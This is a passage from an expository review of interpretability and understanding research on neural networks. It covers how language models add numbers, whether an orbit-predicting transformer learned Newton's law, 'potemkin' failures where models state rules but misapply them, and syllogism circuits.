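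To test the labels, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. Several heuristics usually supported the same answer, so the model seldom failed when it lost one type. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer in Pythia reduced accuracy almost to zero.

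On average, the problems Llama 3 got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics than those it got right, so a lack of heuristics does not seem to explain its mistakes. The neurons pushed slightly less strongly towards the correct answer on the problems it got wrong. In Pythia, the heuristics developed gradually during training, with no sign that they had replaced another method.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models add using a "bag of heuristics", rather than by memorising every sum or following a robust algorithm. They acknowledge that people chose the categories of heuristics, and that the model may use different ones.

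### Numbers on a helix

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) starts with how models represent numbers. It examines Llama-3.1-8B and two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which look more orderly in this study. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J was right 80.5 per cent of the time, Pythia 77.2 per cent and Llama 98 per cent.

The researchers found that a number's activations roughly follow a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase:

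$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}.$$

The first entry grows steadily with the number, like height on the staircase. The other eight place the number on four circles, with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the table of weights $C$ turns all nine entries into activations. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. These angles add up to one and a half turns, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the two angles add up to 0.95 of a turn, and neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error gives a nearby number. The two circles therefore provide much the same information as Claude's two paths.

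To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it an addition problem with the wrong first number and inserted the helix values for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the real activations and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not have this effect. The evidence suggests that attention heads bring both numbers to the last position, that MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for their sum, and that later layers turn it into an answer.

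Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add angles, as the clock-arithmetic network does. They couldn't confirm this because they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other models, and the researchers accept that adding angles may be only one of several methods the models use.

### One adding mechanism for months, weekdays and hours

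Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) show in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. It does this even though Joshua Engels and colleagues had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and going halfway round that circle would be a natural way to get the answer.

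Researchers searched the residual stream for directions that carry a single item, such as the starting month. If they copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, two months after October. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately. After it, they could do this much less reliably, but they could swap the result. Separate searches for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums pointed to the same layer.

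The most direct evidence comes from copying results between tasks. When the researchers copied the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. In trials of this second kind, it gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time, and never a month. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March, so the model had not yet subtracted 12 at the point where the result was copied.

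Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in layer 18, account for most of the layer's contribution to these calculations. The table shows accuracy for ordinary sums of numbers up to 100 and for offsets of at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons off | All other neurons in the layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
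| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |

The neurons form groups for circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers, not clocks or calendars. Queloz and Beckmann illustrate the mechanism with "eight months after June", where the model has to add 8 and 6. These are the angles on four of the circles, with the totals up to 24 that each result allows:

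| Period | June (6) | Eight | Result | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

As in the clock-arithmetic network, the extra circles help separate close candidates. For example, 13 and 14 are 18 degrees apart on the circle with period 20, but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons for the period-2 circle, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct answer was even, or even when it was odd.

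Later layers then have to turn 14 into February. The researchers didn't analyse this step, but it seems to be where the model most often fails. With offsets of up to two years, the model answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when the total was higher. If it simply went round a circle of months, passing December should not affect its accuracy. Like the taxi network, the model often had the right information but did not use it correctly. When it named the wrong month, copying its result into an ordinary sum still revealed the correct total in 63 per cent of trials.

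The study covers only one model, and its explanation fits weekdays less well than months. Llama seems to number weekdays from an unusual starting point, with Monday as 5, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

### Whether heuristics exclude understanding

If a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less", a teacher can reasonably conclude that the pupil doesn't understand the problems. A sceptic might say the same of a model that adds using a collection of heuristics. The sceptic would argue that because the model's answers depend partly on a simple heuristic that would be unreliable on its own, they don't come from a sound procedure and so don't show understanding. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the heuristic exclusion fallacy.

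The conclusion doesn't follow, because other parts of the model may supply what the heuristic lacks. Neither an estimate of 92 nor a final digit of 5 is enough to give the sum of 36 + 59, but together they determine that it is 95.

The neurons in Llama show the same thing on a smaller scale. Many of them multiply two signals. In one neuron, the first signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. On its own, this neuron seems to follow a narrow rule about a few combinations of hours. But it is one of six neurons for the circle with period 5, and their combined output points roughly to the right place on that circle. So a researcher who catalogues single neurons will find heuristics, even though studying how their outputs add up may reveal an algorithm in the same model.

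Queloz and Beckmann are right that finding a heuristic doesn't rule out understanding, but a particular collection of heuristics may still work poorly. GPT-J gets about one in five of these simple sums wrong, so its heuristics, taken together, aren't precise even within this small range.

The quality of the heuristics also matters. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, and rounding two numbers leaves their sum roughly unchanged, so Claude's two paths each reflect something true about addition in general. The pupil's rule about "more" reflects only how textbook problems tend to use the word. On accounts that treat understanding as a grasp of connections, Claude therefore has a better claim than the pupil to understand what it is doing, even though the pupil could explain his method accurately.

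### Evidence for a general procedure

Checking the range of numbers over which each part of a model is active can help distinguish a general procedure from many narrow ones. A neuron for last digits 6 and 9 can help with both 36 + 59 and 4,036 + 2,859, while a neuron for results between 150 and 180 can help with neither. A model that combined last digits with bands of results ten numbers wide would need 20 bands for totals below 200 and 200 bands for totals below 2,000, but the same 100 pairs of last digits would serve for both. School addition needs only the one-digit table and a rule for carrying, however long the numbers are. By this measure, Claude's last-digit path is more general than its path for rough sizes.

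The range of sums tested also affects how well an experiment can distinguish a helix from a bag of heuristics. A neuron that belongs to a circle with period 100 should become active again when the total rises by 100, but a neuron that responds to a fixed range should not. Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums stay below 200, which is less than two turns of their largest circle, so they provide little evidence for deciding between the two.

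Another test is whether the model uses the same parts when the question looks different. The 28 neurons work for months, weekdays and hours, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) extends the comparison to arithmetic in symbols, text and code. But using the same parts doesn't guarantee correct answers. When Feucht and colleagues reworded the question about months to ask when a pregnant woman would give birth, Llama's accuracy fell from 81 to 19 per cent.

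Evidence for heuristics doesn't necessarily count against an exact procedure, since a model may contain both. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tests which candidate rules best predict a model's comparisons and best match its responses to interventions, but it acknowledges that its results don't rule out that the model also computes some comparisons exactly.

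A model's errors can reveal that it adds longer numbers by a different method, even to researchers who can't inspect its internals. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a formula for how accuracy should fall as numbers get longer, assuming the model uses the same method throughout. The formula fitted Gemini Flash and a DeepSeek model but failed completely for Gemini Pro, whose errors were erratic. When the prompt made all three models split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed series of steps, the formula fitted Gemini Pro as well. This suggests that Gemini Pro had been using different methods for different lengths, though its errors can't show what those methods were.

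## Planetary orbits and the law of gravitation

It is hard to tell from a language model's sums which method of adding produced them. Planetary orbits pose the same problem in a famous form, because astronomers could predict them well before anyone knew what caused them. Around 1600, Tycho Brahe recorded where the planets had been, and could extend his lists to work out where they would soon be. Johannes Kepler then found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton derived these ellipses from a force between any two bodies,

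$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Freeborn uses this history to show that understanding comes in degrees. Kepler derived from a simple curve what Brahe had to list, and Newton derived the curve from a force.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravitation. (Keyon Vafa also led the taxi study.) They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The stars differed in mass by up to a factor of ten. They left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny. They turned each system into a sequence of 1,000 observations, spaced either a week or six months apart.

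The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Each bin was about 0.014 astronomical units wide, where one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position.

On new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the data ($R^2 > 0.9999$). Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

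### The inductive bias probe

A few examples are always compatible with countless patterns, so anything that generalises from them must favour some patterns over others. These preferences are its inductive bias. Someone who knows Newton's laws and sees a few measurements of an unfamiliar quantity will first look for a formula in terms of masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned the laws should do much the same, and they built a test on this idea:

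1. Choose a supposed world model, which assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$.
2. Make many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the trained network on each dataset $D$, which gives a prediction function $\hat m_D$.
4. Compare the predictions of all the copies on new inputs.

When there are finitely many states and the outputs are 0 or 1, the test gives two scores. One measures whether the copies respect the state, by giving the same output for inputs that share it:

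$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big).$$

The other measures whether they distinguish different states:

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) \neq \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

The simplest world they tested is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, an article about the study, Vafa compares it to a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out "right", "left" or "stay". Suppose there are five pads and the frog starts on pad 1. For each new task, a coin toss gives every pad a 0 or a 1, and a copy of the network learns from some labelled sequences of calls. These are invented answers for three new sequences on four such tasks:

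| Calls | Final pad | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right, right | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two sequences that end on pad 2 get the same answer in three tasks out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. Their answers differ from those for the sequence that ends on pad 4 in three comparisons out of eight, so D-IB is 0.375. A network that kept track of the pads would score 1 for R-IB but only about 0.5 for D-IB, because two pads get the same label by chance half the time. Both scores are needed, since a network that always answered 0 would have a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores in their results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

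Orbits have infinitely many states, so the researchers used a graded version of the test. For every pair of inputs, they measured how close the copies' predictions were across all the tasks:

$$\hat I(x, x') = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(\hat m_D(x) - \hat m_D(x'))^2\big].$$

They did the same for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state and learns the same tasks. If the network generalises from the state, it should give similar predictions for the same pairs as the oracle does.

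### Orbits and forces

The state of an orbit consists of the masses and the planet's position and velocity relative to its star. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 examples each, in which the output was a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. The network did badly, and its copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better, even when the researchers showed it two outputs from every orbit it had to complete.

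They also fine-tuned the original network on forces directly. They gave it the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force at 1 per cent of the positions, and had it predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. The labels contained enough information, because an oracle that looked up the two labelled positions with the most similar states predicted the forces well.

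To find out what law the predictions implied, the researchers fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems and applied symbolic regression. This is a program that tries out combinations of operations, here including addition, multiplication and sines, to find a short formula that fits the data. They ran it on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, including

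$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad\text{and}\quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \tfrac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

The formula on the left doesn't even contain the distance. With the oracle's predictions, the program found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample, which is slightly stronger than their results support. The samples, which they call galaxies, were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If those predictions followed no simple formula, the program would fit different accidental patterns in each sample. The results are good evidence that the fine-tuned network doesn't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that it follows several other laws.

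General language models did little better in a smaller test. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in mid-2025, the positions of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them. The prompt described the planet and its sun but didn't label the numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions for the other moments were poor, and symbolic regression on the predictions found simple but wrong formulas. Newton's law was certainly in the models' training text, so at least part of their failure was in recognising where it applied.

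### Lily pads and Othello boards

The networks scored well on a row of two or three positions, and worse as the number rose to five. Vafa and colleagues compared transformers with designs such as the LSTM and Mamba-2, which carry forward a running summary of the sequence. They also ran the test on networks that had no training before the new tasks.

| Network | Five positions, R-IB | Five positions, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
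|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the trained networks almost always predicted legal moves. Yet training on Othello games didn't improve the transformer's scores on the probe, which is surprising given how clearly other researchers have read and edited the board state inside such networks.

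This is partly because the networks group states by their legal moves. The three middle lily pads allow the same calls, and the networks confused them more often than pads that allow different calls. The Othello transformer also distinguished boards with the same legal moves less well than boards with different ones, with a D-IB of 0.46 against 0.63. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the whole board, the networks often drew a wrong board that had the right legal moves. The taxi network grouped its intersections in a similar way.

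When the researchers trained networks to tell which player had more discs on the board, the transformer that had learned from Othello games reached 96 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for one with no earlier training. Its earlier training had evidently taught it something useful about the board that the probe's score did not reflect. Across designs, higher probe scores still tended to go with better results on new tasks of this kind, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97.

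### Does fine-tuning erase what it should reveal?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and argue that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They left the network's weights unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its tenth-layer activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe given only the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. On the real orbit of Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's correlation was about −0.9, as if the Sun repelled the planet.

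Internò and colleagues then compared the network before and after fine-tuning and found that its later layers had changed most. The planet's speed and its distance from the star had become harder to read from the network, while its mass was as readable as before. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could fit the data without quantities it needed for other data.

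Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. On a simulation of exploding stars, where all the networks tested predicted poorly, the linear probe's estimates of the energy were off by 140 per cent on average. Fine-tuning the whole network reduced this error to 18 per cent, but only because the network learned the task during the test.

These findings weaken the case that the orbit network knew nothing about forces. They don't establish that it knew Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 means that the readings account for at most 83 per cent of the variation in the force, and for Venus the correlation was only about 0.4. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's readings, the best formula had a term in $1/r^2$ but added nested sines to it. One of the simpler candidates was

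$$F \approx \frac{1}{1/r + 1.16},$$

which describes a force that grows with distance. The linear probe also learned from more varied data than the fine-tuned network did, so part of the gap between them may come from the data.

Vafa and colleagues can also reply that they were asking a different question, namely whether a network's knowledge of forces survives fine-tuning and helps with the new task. This matters because people adapt trained networks to new tasks by fine-tuning them. If a hundred examples are enough to erase the knowledge, it is fragile at best.

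### A poor map of space

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original network failed and trace the failure to how it received its data. Each of the 7,000 tokens for a coordinate starts training with its own random list of 768 numbers. The tokens for two neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn which bins lie close together.

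The network learned the coordinate only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for the direction in its token table that best matched the true coordinate, and got an $R^2$ of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 astronomical units, the typical error is about 11 units, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit in the learned coordinates, it broke up into four fuzzy clumps. Gravitational force depends on distance, so the network couldn't compute it accurately from this map alone. But its predictions were far more precise than the map, so it must recover finer positions in some less direct way. Liu and colleagues grant that it could store a better map in a non-linear form.

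They studied what makes such a map form in small networks trained on waves in one dimension. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the map's shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of bins thus requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 bins, adding data helped less at larger scales, and using a longer list of numbers for each token didn't help. Using only 128 bins helped a great deal, but fewer bins make predictions less precise.

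The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves as numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found out why. When a network continues an orbit from its own predictions, small errors build up, and the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit the damage because every prediction has to land in one of the bins. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact:

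$$L = \sum_i \big\|\, r_{i+1} - f(r_i + \sigma\epsilon_i, \dots, r_0 + \sigma\epsilon_0) \,\big\|^2.$$

Here $f$ is the network, $r_i$ the position at step $i$, $\epsilon_i$ random noise and $\sigma$ its strength. The network learns to predict the right next position from slightly wrong earlier ones, as it must when it continues its own predictions. With a moderate amount of noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks with tokens, regardless of the amount of training data.

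### Ellipses or forces

One can predict an orbit either by fitting an ellipse to all the past positions and continuing the curve, as Kepler might have done, or by working out the force at each moment. The second method needs only two positions. If $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, a standard approximation is

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} - \frac{GM\, r_i}{|r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $M$ is the star's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. Take a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM = 1$ and $\Delta t = 0.2$. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The force shifts this by 0.04 towards the star, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

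Liu and colleagues therefore varied how many past positions the network could use. To tell which method a network had learned, they trained linear probes for the quantities each method calculates. The "Keplerian" quantities were the ellipse's long and short axes and a vector that gives its orientation and how stretched it is. The "Newtonian" ones were the strength of the force and its two components. They used the highest $R^2$ from any layer.

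| Past positions available | Ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

Between these extremes, the ellipse gradually became more readable and the force less readable as the number of positions a network could use increased.

The labels exaggerate a real difference between the two networks. In this simulation, the planet's position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse, so both networks have the information needed for either. The networks differ in which quantities they compute in a form that the next layer could use directly. A linear probe can detect this difference, with each network serving as a control for the other.

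The probes don't show that a network uses the force to find the next position. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrate the general problem with a simulated pole on a cart. They took a model whose internal state was exactly the true state and added noise to the step that calculates the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the predictions drifted and a controller that relied on them did worse. Liu's networks predict well, so they must calculate the next step correctly, but they may not use the force that the probes found to do so.

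Intervening on the network's activations could settle this. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) reports such an intervention on transformers that predict the motion of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring. For this system, a fixed table of numbers called a matrix exponential turns the current position and velocity into the next ones. The study found this method's intermediate quantities in the activations, and changing them altered the predictions as expected. Nobody has yet reported a similar edit of the force inside a network that predicts orbits.

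### Does a network that fits ellipses understand less?

The networks that could use more past positions made smaller errors over the following 50 steps, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less affected by an error in any one of them. An ellipse also reduces a whole orbit to a few numbers, so on accounts of understanding based on unification and compression, the network with the long context understands a good deal about orbits.

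Causal accounts separate the two networks more clearly, because they concern what would happen if something interfered. Suppose a collision makes a planet on a circular orbit 10 per cent faster. At its most distant point, the planet would then be about 53 per cent further from the star than before. A network that computes forces would need only two new positions to follow the planet. At that point, a network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still be using 98 from the old orbit, which no longer help predict the planet's path. Liu and colleagues suspect that only networks that capture the mechanism will work in situations very unlike their training data, but they haven't tested this.

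Their "Newtonian" network also learned less of the law than its name suggests. They fixed $GM$ at 1 in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. At most, it learned how one particular star attracts objects at different distances. If the star's mass doubled, both networks would make wrong predictions.

Freeborn points out that even Newton couldn't fully explain why gravity weakens with the square of the distance. Carl Friedrich Gauss later showed that this is expected if a field spreads out evenly from a point in three-dimensional space. A network that fits ellipses therefore understands less than one that computes forces, just as Kepler understood less than Newton, but it still understands far more than one that only has a list of positions.

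### Transformers or the set-up

Liu and colleagues found that the poor map of space came from the set-up and had a simple remedy. Their results show that the original failure wasn't due to a general inability of transformers to represent forces.

The remedy for the ellipses is less general, because a network limited to two positions couldn't have solved the original task, in which the stars had different masses. Two positions are enough to work out how fast a planet is moving, but it takes at least three to work out how strongly its path bends, and so how heavy the star is. It remains open whether a transformer would learn to compute forces if it also had to infer the star's mass.

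Limiting the context also builds in part of the answer, that only the most recent motion matters. Freeborn discusses how much credit a network deserves in such cases, using two networks trained on Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves directly to the planet's position in the sky. The other had Kepler's ellipse built in and only had to find its measurements. It found a year of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, a measure of how stretched the ellipse is, of 0.096, close to the modern values of 687 and 0.093. This network hardly discovered that orbits are ellipses, but Freeborn notes that Kepler, too, searched only among simple geometric curves. Liu and colleagues built in much less, since a context of two positions does not imply an inverse-square law.

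A machine learning model can also train successfully on other kinds of system without modelling their dynamics well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested TD-MPC2, which learns to control simulated machines. When it learned from images, it controlled a pendulum well, but its internal predictions of the pendulum's motion were almost worthless. When they removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with those predictions alone, its performance collapsed.

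Training rewards accurate prediction, and a model given many past positions predicts orbits better by fitting an ellipse than by computing forces. More data of the same kind wouldn't change that. Training would favour computing forces only if the data included cases where ellipses fail, such as collisions or planets heavy enough to disturb one another. The simulations in both studies left these cases out.

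## Models that state a rule correctly and then break it

The networks that predict orbits can't put a law into words, so researchers had to infer one from their predictions. A language model can state a rule, so anyone can compare the rule with what the model then does. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example. The researchers asked GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", in that order. GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft", but when they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it said no.

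GPT-4o could explain the rule and check a rhyme, but it didn't apply the rule when writing. In people these three abilities usually go together. Someone who can define the scheme and hear that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out" would be unlikely to offer it as the rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the fake village fronts that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great.

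### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

A teacher can't check every haiku a pupil might write, so she asks for a definition and perhaps an example or two. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand things in only a few regular ways. A pupil who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

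They put the argument formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that assigns 1 to every string it counts as a correct use of the concept and 0 to every other string. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation and $F_h$ the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*.$$

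Suppose that pupils understand "haiku" in only three ways: as lines of five, seven and five syllables, as lines of five, eight and five, or as any three short lines. A teacher could then ask whether a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. This question is a keystone because only pupils with the correct interpretation will say no. But a model might follow the correct rule except when a poem mentions a cat. It would also say no, and the teacher would wrongly conclude that it understands haiku.

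On this argument, exams written for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. Otherwise, a high score still predicts how a model will do on similar questions, but not whether it can do everything else a person with that score could do.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the argument is wrong about people, because students often memorise definitions and standard problems and pass exams without understanding the subject deeply. The formal argument still holds, since a larger set of human misunderstandings only means that a keystone needs more questions. But the objection counts against using a definition as the keystone, as Mancoridis and colleagues did in their main test.

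### Defining, using and checking 32 concepts

The test covers 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models had to define each one, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, writing their own examples under certain constraints, and editing examples so that they became or stopped being instances of the concept.

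The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues double the share for classification, where guessing would be right half the time, so that a model that guesses scores 1. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing. The doubled rate of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples.

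A separate measure, incoherence, tests whether a model classifies its own examples consistently. The researchers had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a new query, whether each item it had written was an example. A model with a consistent misconception would never contradict itself, so contradictions suggest that the model doesn't apply a single interpretation of the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases, which the paper doubles to give an incoherence score of 0.22.

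These are the results for the seven models that took both tests, with all doubling removed:

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Contradicts itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
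| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained to reason at length, hardly ever contradicted itself but made more editing mistakes than DeepSeek-V3. Evidently, a model can be consistent without applying rules correctly.

The researchers also automated the search for potemkins. When a model correctly answered a question from a broad collection of exams, they had it write and answer five related questions, then grade its answers in a separate query. They also had it grade versions of the answers to which it had added a subtle error. The grades were wrong in 31 per cent of cases, which becomes 0.62 after the same doubling as before. Claude once correctly wrote that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, and then marked this answer wrong.

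Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. However, each case gives the model two chances to go wrong. If it answered 19 per cent of questions wrongly and independently gave the wrong verdict on 19 per cent of answers, the two would clash in

$$2 \times 0.19 \times 0.81 \approx 31\%$$

of cases. So the result is compatible with a model that is right about four times out of five at each step.

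### What the failure rates include

The LessWrong post also criticises the doubling, which makes the rates harder to read, and the lack of a comparison with people. (Its corrected table wrongly halves the figures for writing and editing as well, which the paper hadn't doubled.) The missing comparison matters more, because the argument depends on people not failing in this way. Mancoridis and colleagues give selected examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks.

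Some of the tasks also test more than the concept. A model might have to write its example of a literary technique on the theme of friendship, with dialogue and the word "gravity". In game theory, it might have to construct a payoff table for two players with three options each and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every writing task in game theory. Someone who understood Pareto optimality might also fail if they had to produce such a table without trial and error.

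The labels for psychological biases are open to dispute. Three psychologists voted on whether each of 40 posts, taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, showed a given bias. The models got 31 to 41 per cent of these classifications wrong. But when the models wrote their own examples of biases, other experts rejected at most 27 per cent of any model's examples, and none of Claude's. Some of the classification errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous posts.

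To address the objection that giving one definition is too easy a test, the researchers simulated stricter tests that also required several correct classifications. Models that passed these did only modestly better on the questions that followed. But to count as understanding a concept, a model had to answer ten of those further questions correctly in a row, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time would do that in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

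These objections make the rates poor estimates of how often models lack a concept. But they don't explain the rhyming failure, where the task was simple and the model's own evaluation contradicted its answer.

The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so its figures are weak evidence about current ones. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested later reasoning models on sentences with nested clauses, where grammar determines who does what, even when the result is odd. In one sentence, Gemini chose "cycled around" as the verb for a bicycle because this made sense, although the grammar required "orbited". In another, the grammatical answer was that a teacher reads rights to a mailman. Gemini declined to answer, DeepSeek reached the correct answer after 3,498 tokens of circular reasoning, and Claude parsed the sentence and answered correctly in 601. So more reasoning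 didn't always stop a model from choosing a plausible meaning over the rule it was supposed to follow.

### Logical form and plausibility

This conflict between rule and plausibility is easier to study in syllogisms, because researchers have found some of the model components that support each side. "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are C" is valid whatever the letters stand for. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium (345 million weights) the two premises and the words "Therefore, all A are", and compared its scores for C and B.

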